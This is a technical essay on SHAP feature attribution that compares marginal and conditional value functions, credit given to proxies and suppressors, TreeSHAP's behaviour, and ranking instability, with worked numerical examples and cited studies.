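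The same effect appears in analyses of which inputs determine whether the output crosses a danger threshold, such as whether a river floods. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) gives examples in which an input that is absent from the model gains credit as its correlation with an important input rises.

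### Experiments with opposite yardsticks

Supporters of each value function have run simulations, and each set of simulations favoured the value function of the people who ran it.

Janzing and colleagues used linear models and treated the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct credit. They started with three Gaussian features and set one coefficient to zero, then drew the other coefficients, the covariances and the row to explain at random in each of 1,000 runs. They repeated this with ten features, three of which had a coefficient of zero. They computed marginal SHAP with the shap package and conditional SHAP with the R package shapr.

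They also used real data from smartphone motion sensors, with 10,299 rows and 561 features. In each of another 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random row. Here they had to estimate the conditional distributions from the data instead of assuming a normal distribution.

The marginal values were closer to the benchmark in all three experiments, and they were most precise for the features with a coefficient of zero. Janzing and colleagues show the errors only as histograms, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

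But the experiments use the marginal SHAP formula for a linear model as their standard, so they measure how far conditional SHAP departs from marginal SHAP, plus the sampling error of both. They show that the two differ on ordinary sensor data, but they can't show that conditional SHAP is wrong.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), who developed the methods in shapr, instead took the conditional value as the truth in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. With three equally correlated Gaussian features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did worse than all of their methods once the correlation passed 0.05. In a simulation with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features, KernelSHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best of their methods.

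In the ten-feature simulations, the tenth feature has no direct influence on the target. Conditional SHAP still credits it when it correlates with the others, so using conditional SHAP as the reference counts a value of zero for that feature as an error. In an appendix, the same authors write that a non-zero value for a feature without influence on the prediction "would be very odd". These positions are compatible only if learning an ignored feature's value counts as influence, as it does under the conditional value function.

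### The case for intervening

One of the two premises in Janzing and colleagues' causal argument for marginal SHAP is that only the numbers entered into the program, not the person's real features, cause its output. If an applicant's income rises, her savings may rise too, but if a clerk types a higher income into the form, the savings entry stays the same.

The second premise is that an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets some inputs and leaves the others alone. The other inputs then stay correlated with each other and lose only their dependence on the values that were set.

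Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that inputs cause outputs, but defenders of conditional SHAP reject the second. They want to know how much information each feature gives about the prediction, and breaking the link between income and savings discards that information.

Rozenfeld takes the causal argument further by asking what conditional SHAP implies about the world if one reads it causally. Some researchers have proposed causal Shapley values, which use a known causal structure among the features and, in the simplest cases, let causes join the coalition before their effects. For f = 2·x1 and the row (1, 1), if X1 causes X2, then X1 always joins first and gets 2, and X2 gets 0. If X2 causes X1, then X2 joins first and gets 1.6, and X1 gets the remaining 0.4. Averaging the two results gives 1.2 for X1 and 0.8 for X2, which are exactly the conditional SHAP values.

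Rozenfeld proves this identity for any model with two features and says the conclusion extends to any number of features. Conditional SHAP thus amounts to averaging the results of two assumptions, that X1 causes X2 and that X2 causes X1. He concludes that conditional SHAP infers causation from correlation and is unsound in principle, while marginal SHAP's problems are practical and can be reduced with better data or models.

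The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion also needs the premise that explainability is ultimately about causality, which Rozenfeld states himself. For someone who knows only X2, the average of 1.6 is a correct forecast of the model's output, and a forecast doesn't imply a causal claim. Conditional SHAP goes wrong only when a reader takes the 0.8 to mean that X2 affected the output. Rozenfeld's premise seems right for the question "why did the program return this number?", which is probably what most people who look at a SHAP chart are asking.

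### Impossible inputs

The main complaint against marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model on impossible rows, like the licensed ten-year-olds. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the further examples of people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. They argue that users can't trust an explanation that rests on such cases.

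Less absurd rows cause the same problem. X1 and X2 differ by more than 2 in about 0.16% of rows in the proxy data, but in about 16% of rows when marginal SHAP draws the two columns independently. A linear model handles these rows without difficulty, but a neural network or boosted tree model may not.

Aas and colleagues looked for such rows using a model trained on real data to predict mortgage default from 28 features, such as the minimum, mean and maximum daily balance of each customer's accounts. KernelSHAP's samples included combinations of balances far outside anything in the training data, while the samples from their own method stayed within its range. The explanations also differed. For one customer, a feature that measured the variability of the credit card balance raised the prediction under one method and lowered it under the other. The correct attributions were not known, so the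 comparison shows only that the two methods differ and that KernelSHAP evaluates the model on unrealistic rows.

The usual marginal form of SHAP also has a security problem. Mase and colleagues cite Slack and others (2020), who built an algorithm that makes unfair predictions for real people and fair-looking ones for synthetic rows. SHAP could then rate the algorithm as fair.

These problems make marginal SHAP less trustworthy for features the model uses, but they don't affect the zero it gives an unused feature. If changing X2 never changes the output, it doesn't change the output on an impossible row either.

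### Credit that ought to be there

Defenders of conditional SHAP also argue that an unused feature sometimes deserves credit. The standard example is a protected attribute such as race, which can affect predictions through other columns, as gender can in the bank's lending data. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to detect this, although they note that a simple correlation analysis can also find the proxy columns.

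Mase and colleagues build a method around this idea and test it on COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. COMPAS does not use race as an input, and outsiders can see its predictions but not the program. The method, cohort Shapley, defines v(S) as the average prediction among the real people in the data who resemble the defendant on the features in S. When S is empty, the average covers everyone, and adding race restricts it to people of the defendant's race. The method requires no synthetic rows or access to the model.

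Very little dependence is enough to give an unused variable credit this way. One of their small examples has three 0/1 variables and the model x1 − 2·x2, which ignores x3. If all eight combinations are equally common, x3 gets zero. If (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the other seven are equally common, conditional averages give x3 a value of 2/63, or about 0.03, in the row (0, 0, 0).

Conditional SHAP can give race credit even when the model does not use it. When race joins first, its contribution is the average prediction for the defendant's group minus the average for everybody, a measure of disparity that an auditor can compute without Shapley's formula. The SHAP value averages this difference with the contributions race makes after other features are known, which are smaller when those features already carry the same information. In the proxy example, X2 got 0.8 out of 2 although the model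 used only X1, a real cause of Y. X2 would have got the same 0.8 if X1 had no effect on Y and had only stood in for X2. So conditional SHAP can show that predictions differ along a protected attribute, but not whether the features responsible are legitimate.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" and conditional SHAP "true to the data", and they support their view with two experiments, one favouring each method.

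The experiment on explaining the model used a logistic regression trained on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, then set to their average values one at a time in that order, up to ten of them. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking gave some credit to features with little or no weight in the model, and changing those does little or nothing to lower an applicant's predicted risk.

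This outcome was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its mean, so ranking by it puts the largest changes first. The experiment still fairly represents a rejected applicant's problem, because the bank's program makes the decision and advice about a column it does not use won't help the applicant.

For the data side, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activities plus noise. Then they trained a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. Both rankings did better than chance, and the conditional one found more of the 40 genes at every point down the list.

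This experiment is the most informative on either side because the list of 40 genes doesn't come from either formula. The lasso tends to keep one gene from a group of correlated ones and drop the rest, and some of the dropped genes are among the 40. The model doesn't use these genes, but they still matter for the drug response. Conditional SHAP gives them credit through their correlation with the gene that the lasso kept. It must also credit correlated genes that do nothing, so it finds more of the relevant genes but also gives false leads, and a biologist would still have to test the genes it credits in the laboratory.

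Choosing a different model can spread credit across correlated features without conditional SHAP. Chen and colleagues also trained an elastic net, a linear model whose penalty encourages correlated features to share weight, and explained it with marginal SHAP. Correlated genes shared the credit because the model itself used them. A researcher who wants credit for every informative gene can therefore choose a model that uses them all, and keep marginal SHAP's guarantee that features the model doesn't use get zero.

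Chen and colleagues think that fidelity to the model is the right aim for most uses of explainable AI. In a more recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the value function as a modelling decision that no experiment can settle. They ask authors to report which value function they used, because two different explanations of the same model and row can otherwise go by the same name.

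### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

For tree models, the "path-dependent" setting of TreeSHAP computes neither marginal nor conditional SHAP exactly. A decision tree tests one feature at each split and returns the number stored at the end of the path. To find v(S), the algorithm walks down the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the row's own branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. For a model made of many trees, it adds up the results.

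TreeSHAP's walk is fast because it needs no synthetic rows and no estimate of a distribution, but it does not handle correlation well. Aas and colleagues expected TreeSHAP to come closer to conditional SHAP than KernelSHAP does. In their ten-feature simulation with skewed data, its error was 1.181, against 1.182 for KernelSHAP. With ten Gaussian features, it did slightly better than KernelSHAP at weak and moderate correlations and worse at strong ones.

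Mase and colleagues state that TreeSHAP cannot credit a variable that the model doesn't use. This holds if no tree splits on the variable, because knowing its value then never changes the path taken through a tree. It can fail if a tree splits on a variable that doesn't affect the output.

Suppose 100 training rows have two binary features, X1 and X2, where 40 rows are (1, 1), 40 are (0, 0), and the other two combinations have 10 each. A tree splits on X2 first, then on X1 in both branches, and returns the value of X1, so its output never depends on X2. For the row (1, 1), v(∅) = 0.5 and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 1. But v({2}) = 0.8, because 40 of the 50 training rows on the branch for X2 = 1 also have X1 = 1. The SHAP value of X2 is therefore ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.15, and that of X1 is 0.35.

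A tree that splits only on X1 makes the same predictions and gives X2 a SHAP value of zero. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore lacks the exclusion property, and its values depend on the tree's structure as well as the function it computes. Random forests easily produce such redundant splits because they choose each split from a random subset of the features, which sometimes includes X2 but not X1.

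Janzing and colleagues note that TreeExplainer in the shap package had changed by November 2019, in line with their argument for marginal averages. The default may differ between versions, so analysts can set `feature_perturbation` to "interventional" themselves rather than rely on it. That setting needs a background data set to average over. With only the trained trees, TreeExplainer can compute only the path-dependent values.

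## Credit for a proxy that the model relies on

Marginal SHAP guarantees a value of zero only for features that the model ignores. Many training methods put weight on a proxy, which then gets a non-zero value even under marginal SHAP.

The calculations so far took f = 2·x1 as the trained model. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, finds nearly that model on the proxy data if there are enough rows. A penalty on large weights or error in measuring X1 moves some weight onto X2.

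### A penalty on large weights

Ridge regression discourages large weights by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights:

E( (Y − w₁X1 − w₂X2)² ) + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

At the minimum, both derivatives are zero. In the proxy data each feature has variance 1, their covariance is 0.8, and their covariances with Y are 2 for X1 and 2·0.8 = 1.6 for X2. This gives two equations:

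(1 + λ)w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 2

0.8w₁ + (1 + λ)w₂ = 1.6

The solution is

w₁ = (0.72 + 2λ) / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

w₂ = 1.6λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.64)

Without a penalty, the weights are 2 and 0. With λ = 0.5 they are 1.72/1.61 ≈ 1.07 and 0.8/1.61 ≈ 0.50.

X2 gets weight because the penalty applies to squared weights. Two weights of 0.75 incur half the penalty of one weight of 1.5, and splitting the weight loses little accuracy because X1 and X2 mostly move together. The lowest total loss (error plus penalty) is 2.33 with X1 alone and 2.07 with both features.

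For a row where both features equal 1, the prediction is about 1.57 above average, and marginal SHAP gives 1.07 to X1 and 0.50 to X2. On a bar plot, the bars would be 0.85 for X1 and 0.40 for X2. Conditional SHAP would shift more of the credit from X1 to X2, giving 0.84 to X1 and 0.73 to X2.

A penalty of 0.5 is heavy, however. Much software sums the squared errors instead of averaging them, so the equivalent setting there is 0.5 times the number of rows, or 500 for a table of 1,000 rows. If the analyst keeps that setting fixed while adding rows, the weight on X2 shrinks towards zero.

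### Error in measuring the real cause

More data does not help if the table contains only an imperfect reading of X1. Suppose the first column records X1 plus an independent error of variance 0.5, as income on a form or blood pressure from a single reading might. The column's variance is now 1.5, but its covariances with X2 and Y are still 0.8 and 2, because the error is unrelated to both. Least squares without any penalty then solves

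1.5w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 2

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 1.6

so that

w₁ = (2 − 0.8·1.6) / (1.5 − 0.64) = 0.72/0.86 ≈ 0.84

w₂ = (1.5·1.6 − 0.8·2) / 0.86 = 0.8/0.86 ≈ 0.93

In a row where both columns equal 1, the irrelevant feature gets a marginal SHAP value of 0.93 and the real cause gets 0.84. These values are the linear model's weights with unlimited data, and because all the variables are jointly normal, no nonlinear model could predict better.

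X2 gets so much weight because it helps correct the measurement error in X1. When the reading of X1 is high and X2 is low, the reading probably overstates X1, and the model lowers its prediction. Without X2, the average squared error would rise from 1.84 to 2.33. X2 still has no effect on Y, but it is no longer redundant because X1 is measured with error.

X1 looks a little more important in the bar plot than in the weights, because a bar also reflects how widely a feature varies, and X1, the noisy column, varies more than X2. The bars are about 0.82 for X1 and 0.74 for X2. The proxy, X2, has the longer bar once the error variance exceeds 0.5625.

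### How trees come to split on proxies

Tree models can pick up proxies even without a penalty or measurement error. A random forest averages many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the rows, and usually considers only a random subset of the features at each split. Boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

Both methods choose splits by comparing features one at a time. At the top of a tree, this compares their marginal associations with the target, so a good proxy looks almost as useful as the real cause. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, using twelve features and a linear target. The first four features correlated at 0.9 with one another and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. When the forest considered only one random feature per split,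 it chose the fourth feature for first splits as often as it chose the two features with coefficients of 5. When it had more candidates, it chose the fourth feature less often than those two, but still more often than two uncorrelated features with coefficients of −5.

The reason is visible in the marginal correlations, which Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) calculated for the same design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. The fourth feature's covariance with the target is 0.9·(5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8, which makes its correlation about 0.78. The features with coefficients of −5, which are uncorrelated with the other features, only reach −0.36. A linear regression on all twelve features recovered the fourth feature's true coefficient of zero almost exactly, whereas a regression on that feature alone gave it a slope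 of 10.8. The forest's importance scores fell between these two results and moved towards the true coefficients as the number of candidates per split rose from one to eight. These scores were permutation importances, which measure how much accuracy falls when a column is shuffled, so their values don't carry over to SHAP. The forest's choice of splits still matters for SHAP, because a tree gives marginal SHAP credit only to features it splits on.

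A tree can also split on X2 when both features are available at every split. On the proxy data, such a tree will start with X1, whose correlation with Y is 0.89, against 0.72 for X2. Further down, each group of rows is small and X1 barely varies within it, so neither feature explains much of the remaining variation in Y. The better split may then be the one that happens to fit the noise, and sometimes that split is on X2.

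A proxy can also outperform any single real cause if it summarises several of them. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a page of SHAP's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who might renew a subscription. Advertising spending had no direct effect on renewal, but it depended on how much a customer used the product and how recently the product had been upgraded, and both of these affected renewal. They trained a model with XGBoost, a popular boosting library, using trees at most two splits deep. Advertising ranked among the top three of eight features by SHAP. One split on advertising could replace separate splits on usage and upgrades, which suits XGBoost because it favours simple trees.

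de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, give a smaller example with y = X1 + X2 + noise and a third feature, X3, that is a noisy copy of X1 + X2. They argue that boosting will split on X3 first. As printed, their X3 contains the noise term of y itself, so it leaks part of the answer and really does improve prediction. The example also works with separate noise. If X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1, X3 correlates with y more strongly than either of them as long as its own noise has a variance below 2.

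### Why a lasso often leaves the proxy out

The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares, so splitting weight between two features no longer reduces the penalty. On the proxy data, minimising half the average squared error plus λ(|w₁| + |w₂|), with λ below 2, gives w₁ = 2 − λ and w₂ = 0. The model's remaining error is then λX1 plus noise, and its covariance with X2 is 0.8λ. The lasso adds a feature only if this covariance exceeds λ, so it leaves X2 out. With a finite sample, X2 gets a nonzero weight when a chance correlation with the noise makes up the missing 0.2λ, which happens easily if λ is small.

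The same check shows that the lasso does not always exclude a proxy. If X3 summarises two real causes, as in the example of de Marchi and colleagues, and the analyst scales it to variance 1, its covariance with the remaining error is 2λ/√(2 + τ²), where τ² is the variance of its own noise. This exceeds λ exactly when τ² is below 2, which is also when a tree splits on X3 first. The lasso then uses X3 however many rows there are. The lasso also does not help against measurement error, because X2 then carries information that the other column lacks.

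### Duplicates

A model's choice between exact copies of a feature is completely arbitrary, since the copies produce identical splits. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) describes adding copies of features to EMBER-2018, a data set for malware detection. An equal split of credit between a feature and its copy would halve the original's credit. With LightGBM, another boosting library, the originals lost 40–50% of their SHAP credit. With XGBoost, some groups of features lost more than 80%, while others briefly gained. Accuracy did not change with either library.

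Neural networks respond to redundant inputs too. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) added two redundant and two random features to a small network's inputs and saw its SHAP values change substantially. They plotted the changes but did not quantify them.

### Right about the model, misleading about the world

Readers may use a SHAP value to learn how an input affects the model's output, or how the real quantity behind that input affects the target. In the ridge example, raising X2 by one raises the prediction by 0.50 but does not change Y. The marginal SHAP value of 0.50 is therefore correct for X2's effect on the prediction but wrong for its effect on Y.

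People need both kinds of answer. If the X2 sensor breaks, an engineer needs to know that the predictions depend on it. If X2 is something a loan applicant can change, the lender would want to know that raising it would improve the applicant's score without making repayment more likely.

Dillon and colleagues describe the same division inside a company. Their simulated customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because heavy users both find more bugs and value the product more. A finance team can use this pattern to forecast revenue, but a team trying to keep customers can't act on it, because adding bugs wouldn't make customers renew. That team could waste money on advertising for the same reason, and the mistake would be harder to notice because advice to advertise more seems reasonable.

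Statisticians had a similar discussion about random forests before SHAP existed. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter to the editor, notes that a feature without an effect of its own can get high importance in a forest. It calls this "not outright wrong", since there are several concepts of importance, but warns that it may surprise people used to regression coefficients. The same seems true of SHAP values for such features.

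### Can a more accurate model solve this?

De Marchi and colleagues argue that explaining even the most accurate model may not explain how the target is generated. Several models can reach the lowest possible error, and some of them use features that play no part in generating the target. Methods that replace a feature's values and run the same model again, as SHAP does, will credit any such feature, because the model's output depends on it. They conclude that one has to retrain the model without the feature. If the new model is just as accurate, the feature was unnecessary.

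Their method, Shapley Marginal Surplus, applies this test to many models. It draws random subsets of the features, trains a model on each, and measures how much the error rises when it drops one feature and retrains. It then averages each feature's contributions over only the most accurate models, the top quarter in their experiments.

They compared the new method with SHAP and other methods on six simulated data sets, using boosted trees. For three of the sets, the score is apparently the share of importance given to features in the true formula. The paper describes it as the share given to other features, but also says that higher is better. On data with a mediator, a feature that passes on the effect of another, SHAP scored 0.70 and the new method 1.00. On a noisy polynomial they scored 0.89 and 0.99, and on weakly correlated data both scored 0.99. For the three strongly correlated sets,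 they measured the angle between each method's importances and the correct ones, where lower is better. SHAP's angles were 1.03, 0.45 and 1.33, against 0.06, 0.28 and 0.44 for the new method.

These results support the claim that an accurate model can be a poor guide to how the data arose, but they are weaker evidence for the alternative. The paper's true formula includes only the features that the target depends on directly, so a cause that works entirely through another measured feature counts as false. The alternative may therefore have earned its perfect score on the mediator data by giving no credit to a real cause. The tests on four real data sets compared only retraining methods, by checking whether two halves of the data gave similar importances, so they don't evaluate SHAP.

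The guarantee that retraining finds the true features also assumes unlimited data that include all of those features. In the proxy data, dropping X2 and retraining leaves the error at 1, so X2 correctly gets no credit. With the noisy reading of X1, the same step raises the error from 1.84 to 2.33, so a retraining method will credit X2, as SHAP does.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

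When several features carry nearly the same information, chance can decide which one the model uses, so retraining may change the SHAP ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose a mechanism for boosted trees. If the first tree splits on feature A instead of a nearly identical feature B, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to split on A, and over many trees A receives most of the credit.

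They tested this on 50 features in ten groups of five, where the features in a group correlated with one another and contributed equally to the target. As a single model grew, its credit became more concentrated within a group, but this didn't happen when they averaged the SHAP values of separately trained models with the same total number of trees. In another experiment, with correlations of 0.9, they varied the training data and the random seed separately. The seed accounted for 41% of the variation in feature importance and the data for 38%. On a breast cancer data set with 30 features, many of them near-duplicates such as radius and perimeter, retraining on the same rows gave feature rankings with an average rank correlation of only 0.376. Since the features in each simulated group contributed equally, the simulations show that credit can be divided arbitrarily among equally important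 features, but they don't show a proxy taking credit from a real cause.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, the same three independent researchers, generalise the point in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). They call a ranking faithful if it matches the importances in the model it explains, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. They prove that no ranking can be all three if training can produce two models that order some pair differently. A complete and stable ranking must put that pair in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They checked the proof by computer.

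The researchers show that training must produce such models if two correlated features play identical roles in the data, the training method treats them alike, and training involves some randomness. Their formulas for the size of the effect rest on stronger assumptions and fit less well. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the feature chosen first will get 5.26 times as many splits as its rivals, but they measured ratios between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. Their claim that a lasso keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group is also too strong. If Y = X1 + X2 and their correlation is below 1, a lasso with enough data gives both features equal weight.

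For evidence from real data, they surveyed 77 public data sets. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each with different random seeds and looked at every pair of features whose absolute correlation exceeded 0.5. They counted a data set as unstable if at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about the order of any such pair. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

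One unstable pair is enough to count toward the 68%, so the figure does not mean that 68% of SHAP rankings are unreliable. The pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter, and this low bar probably explains part of the rise with the number of features. The result also depends on training settings that use a random 80% of rows and columns. When the researchers turned this sampling off, XGBoost gave identical rankings for every seed, but training on different subsets of the rows brought the instability back.

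A correlated pair may not flip if one feature is much more important than the other. In a set of LendingClub loans, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much and the order never changed. It is unclear how large the gap in importance must be, because the paper's figures conflict. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the two coefficients, the flip rate is 48% in one table and zero in another.

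When flips occur, they can affect individuals. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model.

However, a stable ranking does not prove that the top features are causes. With the noisy reading of X1, every retraining on a large sample gives X2 a weight close to 0.93, so the proxy still gets credit each time.

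## Suppressors: useful to the model, unrelated to the target

Unlike a proxy, a suppressor carries no information about the target on its own, but an accurate model may still have to give it a large weight.

In the suppressor data, X1 is the target Y plus noise D, X2 is D alone, and the model f = x1 − x2 returns Y exactly. The best prediction of Y from X1 alone is x1/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. The best prediction from X2 alone is always 0, with a mean squared error of 1, which is the variance of Y.

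In a row where both features equal 2, D is 2 and Y is 0. The model predicts 0, which is also its average prediction, so the two SHAP values must sum to 0. Marginal SHAP gives each feature its coefficient times its difference from its mean, so X1 gets 2 and X2 gets −2.

Conditional SHAP needs the four values of v. Both v(∅) and v({1,2}) are 0. Knowing X2 reveals nothing about Y, so v({2}) is 0 too. Y and D contribute equally to X1 on average, so v({1}) = 1. This gives

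φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 0.5

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = −0.5

On a bar plot, X1 and X2 would have bars of 1.13 and 0.80 under marginal SHAP, and 0.63 and 0.28 under conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP guarantees a value of zero only for features the model doesn't use, and this model uses X2. More data wouldn't bring X2's bar to zero, since −1 is the correct weight for X2.

X2 is useful because X1 mixes the target, Y, with the noise, D. If we know only that X1 is 2, our best guess is that Y and D are 1 each. If we then learn that D is 2, Y must be 0. Y and D are unrelated across all rows, but among rows with the same X1, a higher D always means a lower Y. Statisticians call X1 a collider because Y and D both influence it, and they call the association that appears between Y and D once X1 is known collider bias. Conditional SHAP credits X2 only when it is added after X1, because the association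 exists only then.

### Two classes and correlated noise

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what many explainable AI (XAI) methods do with a suppressor. Their target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature, X1, is z plus noise, and the second, X2, is only noise. The two noise terms are normally distributed, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. So X2 is again independent of the target, but it now measures the noise in X1 imperfectly.

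The best classifier adds up the weighted features and picks the class by the sign of the sum. Its weights are

w₁ = α

w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂

where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²) merely scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. The product (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ is the best guess of the noise in X1, and the classifier subtracts it. Because the classifier is linear, marginal SHAP gives

φ₁ = α·x₁

φ₂ = −α·(c·s₁/s₂)·x₂

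Under conditional SHAP, the suppressor gets

φ₂ = (α/2)·( c²·h(x₁) − (c·s₁/s₂)·x₂ )

and X1 gets the rest of the score. Here h(x₁) is the average noise in X1 among rows with that value of X1. The formula looks awkward, but it equals half the suppressor's weight times the difference between x₂ and the value one would expect after seeing x₁. An unsurprising reading of X2 therefore earns no credit.

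Let c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5. The weights are then about 0.70 for X1 and −0.71 for the suppressor, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Adding the suppressor raises the best classifier's accuracy from about 87% to about 97%. In a row where both features equal 1, the estimated noise in X1 is 1.01, so the score is close to zero. For that row, marginal SHAP gives 0.70 to X1 and −0.71 to the suppressor, and conditional SHAP gives 0.31 and −0.32.

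Wilming and colleagues warn that keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the real feature. In their example, with c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the weights are about 0.44 for X1 and 0.90 for X2, the suppressor. But a weight depends on the units of its feature, and X2 varies little here. The marginal SHAP bars take the spread into account and are 0.51 for X1 and 0.28 for X2. In this two-feature problem, the suppressor's bar is always shorter, because X2 can cancel at most the noise in X1, and X1 also contains the signal.

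With more features, a suppressor can have the largest mean absolute SHAP value. Suppose two microphones pick up the same voice and the same hum, each with a little static of its own, and a third picks up only the hum. A linear model that predicts the voice will give the first two weights of about ½ each and the third a weight of about −1. If voice and hum both have variance 1, the mean absolute SHAP values are about 0.56 for each of the first two microphones and 0.80 for the third.

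The result also depends on the value function. Wilming and colleagues tried one that multiplies the weight of each feature in the coalition by that feature's correlation with the target and sums the products. The suppressor then gets zero because its correlation is zero. This works only if the weights stay fixed. If the analyst instead retrains the model for each coalition and uses the share of variance it explains, X2 in the suppressor data gets a quarter of the total, because adding it after X1 raises that share from a half to one.

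### Sixty-four pixels

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on images of 8 × 8 pixels. The two classes differed in a pattern of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor pattern, unrelated to the class, covered the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise affected every pixel. The upper right pixels therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use them to remove the distractor from the upper left.

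The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each set. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. The researchers then measured how well each explanation method separated the pixels that differed between the classes from the other pixels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

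LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, and two methods based on shuffling pixels stayed at about 0.6 even when the signal was strong. SHAP did moderately well, but its average map still gave significant importance to the upper right corner. Four methods that use the covariance between pixels scored close to 1. The correlation of each pixel with the classifier's output, which is nearly what a marginal-correlation filter measures, scored next highest.

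These scores measure how well each method agrees with a definition of importance under which the upper right pixels are unimportant. A method that reported the classifier's weights exactly would also score lower, because an accurate classifier needs those pixels. The experiment tested SHAP only in a setting that accounts for correlations, so it provides little evidence about marginal SHAP.

### Breakfast and diabetes

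Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example that shows how a reader could go wrong. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to check for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes (Y = 1), and

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and both raise glucose, so C is a suppressor.

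By Bayes' rule, a patient with a reading of 140 has about a 61% probability of diabetes if we don't know what they ate for breakfast. If they ate 100 units of carbohydrate, the meal explains the high reading and the probability falls to about 2%. If they ate only 20 units, diabetes is almost certain.

Martin and Haufe define v(S) as the average of the target given the features in S, which matches conditional SHAP for an ideal model. For the patient with the large breakfast, C adds nothing if it joins first and about −0.59 if it joins after G, so its value is the average, about −0.30. On a chart of many patients, high values of C go with negative SHAP values, as if a big breakfast protected against diabetes. Marginal SHAP has the same problem. For the log-odds of diabetes, it gives C a value of −0.16·(C − 60).

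Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a genuine risk factor's Shapley values. In another of their simulations, a higher BMI raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. Once the blood sugar measures are known, a high BMI partly explains them, which weakens the evidence for diabetes, so the Shapley values for BMI are mostly negative for patients with a high BMI. BMI isn't a suppressor in the sense used here, because it predicts diabetes on its own, so a screen for marginal association wouldn't remove it.

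### Should importance require association?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that explanation methods should never credit features like C. Their criterion is the statistical association property. For a feature Xⱼ with importance eⱼ, it requires

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

The requirement still allows a method to give zero importance to an associated feature, for example because the model doesn't use it. Haufe co-wrote both of the Wilming studies and the diabetes paper, so the case for the property comes largely from one research group.

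People use explanations for at least three purposes. One is to check a model. If the prevalence of a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, a model may still use age to correct for the rise in blood pressure with age. A doctor who sees age near the top of the chart may then distrust a good model or wrongly conclude that age matters for the disease. Another purpose is scientific discovery, where a highlighted gene may only correct for noise in another measurement. A third is to find something to change, but changing a suppressor may alter the prediction without altering the outcome. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the property is necessary for all three purposes but not sufficient.

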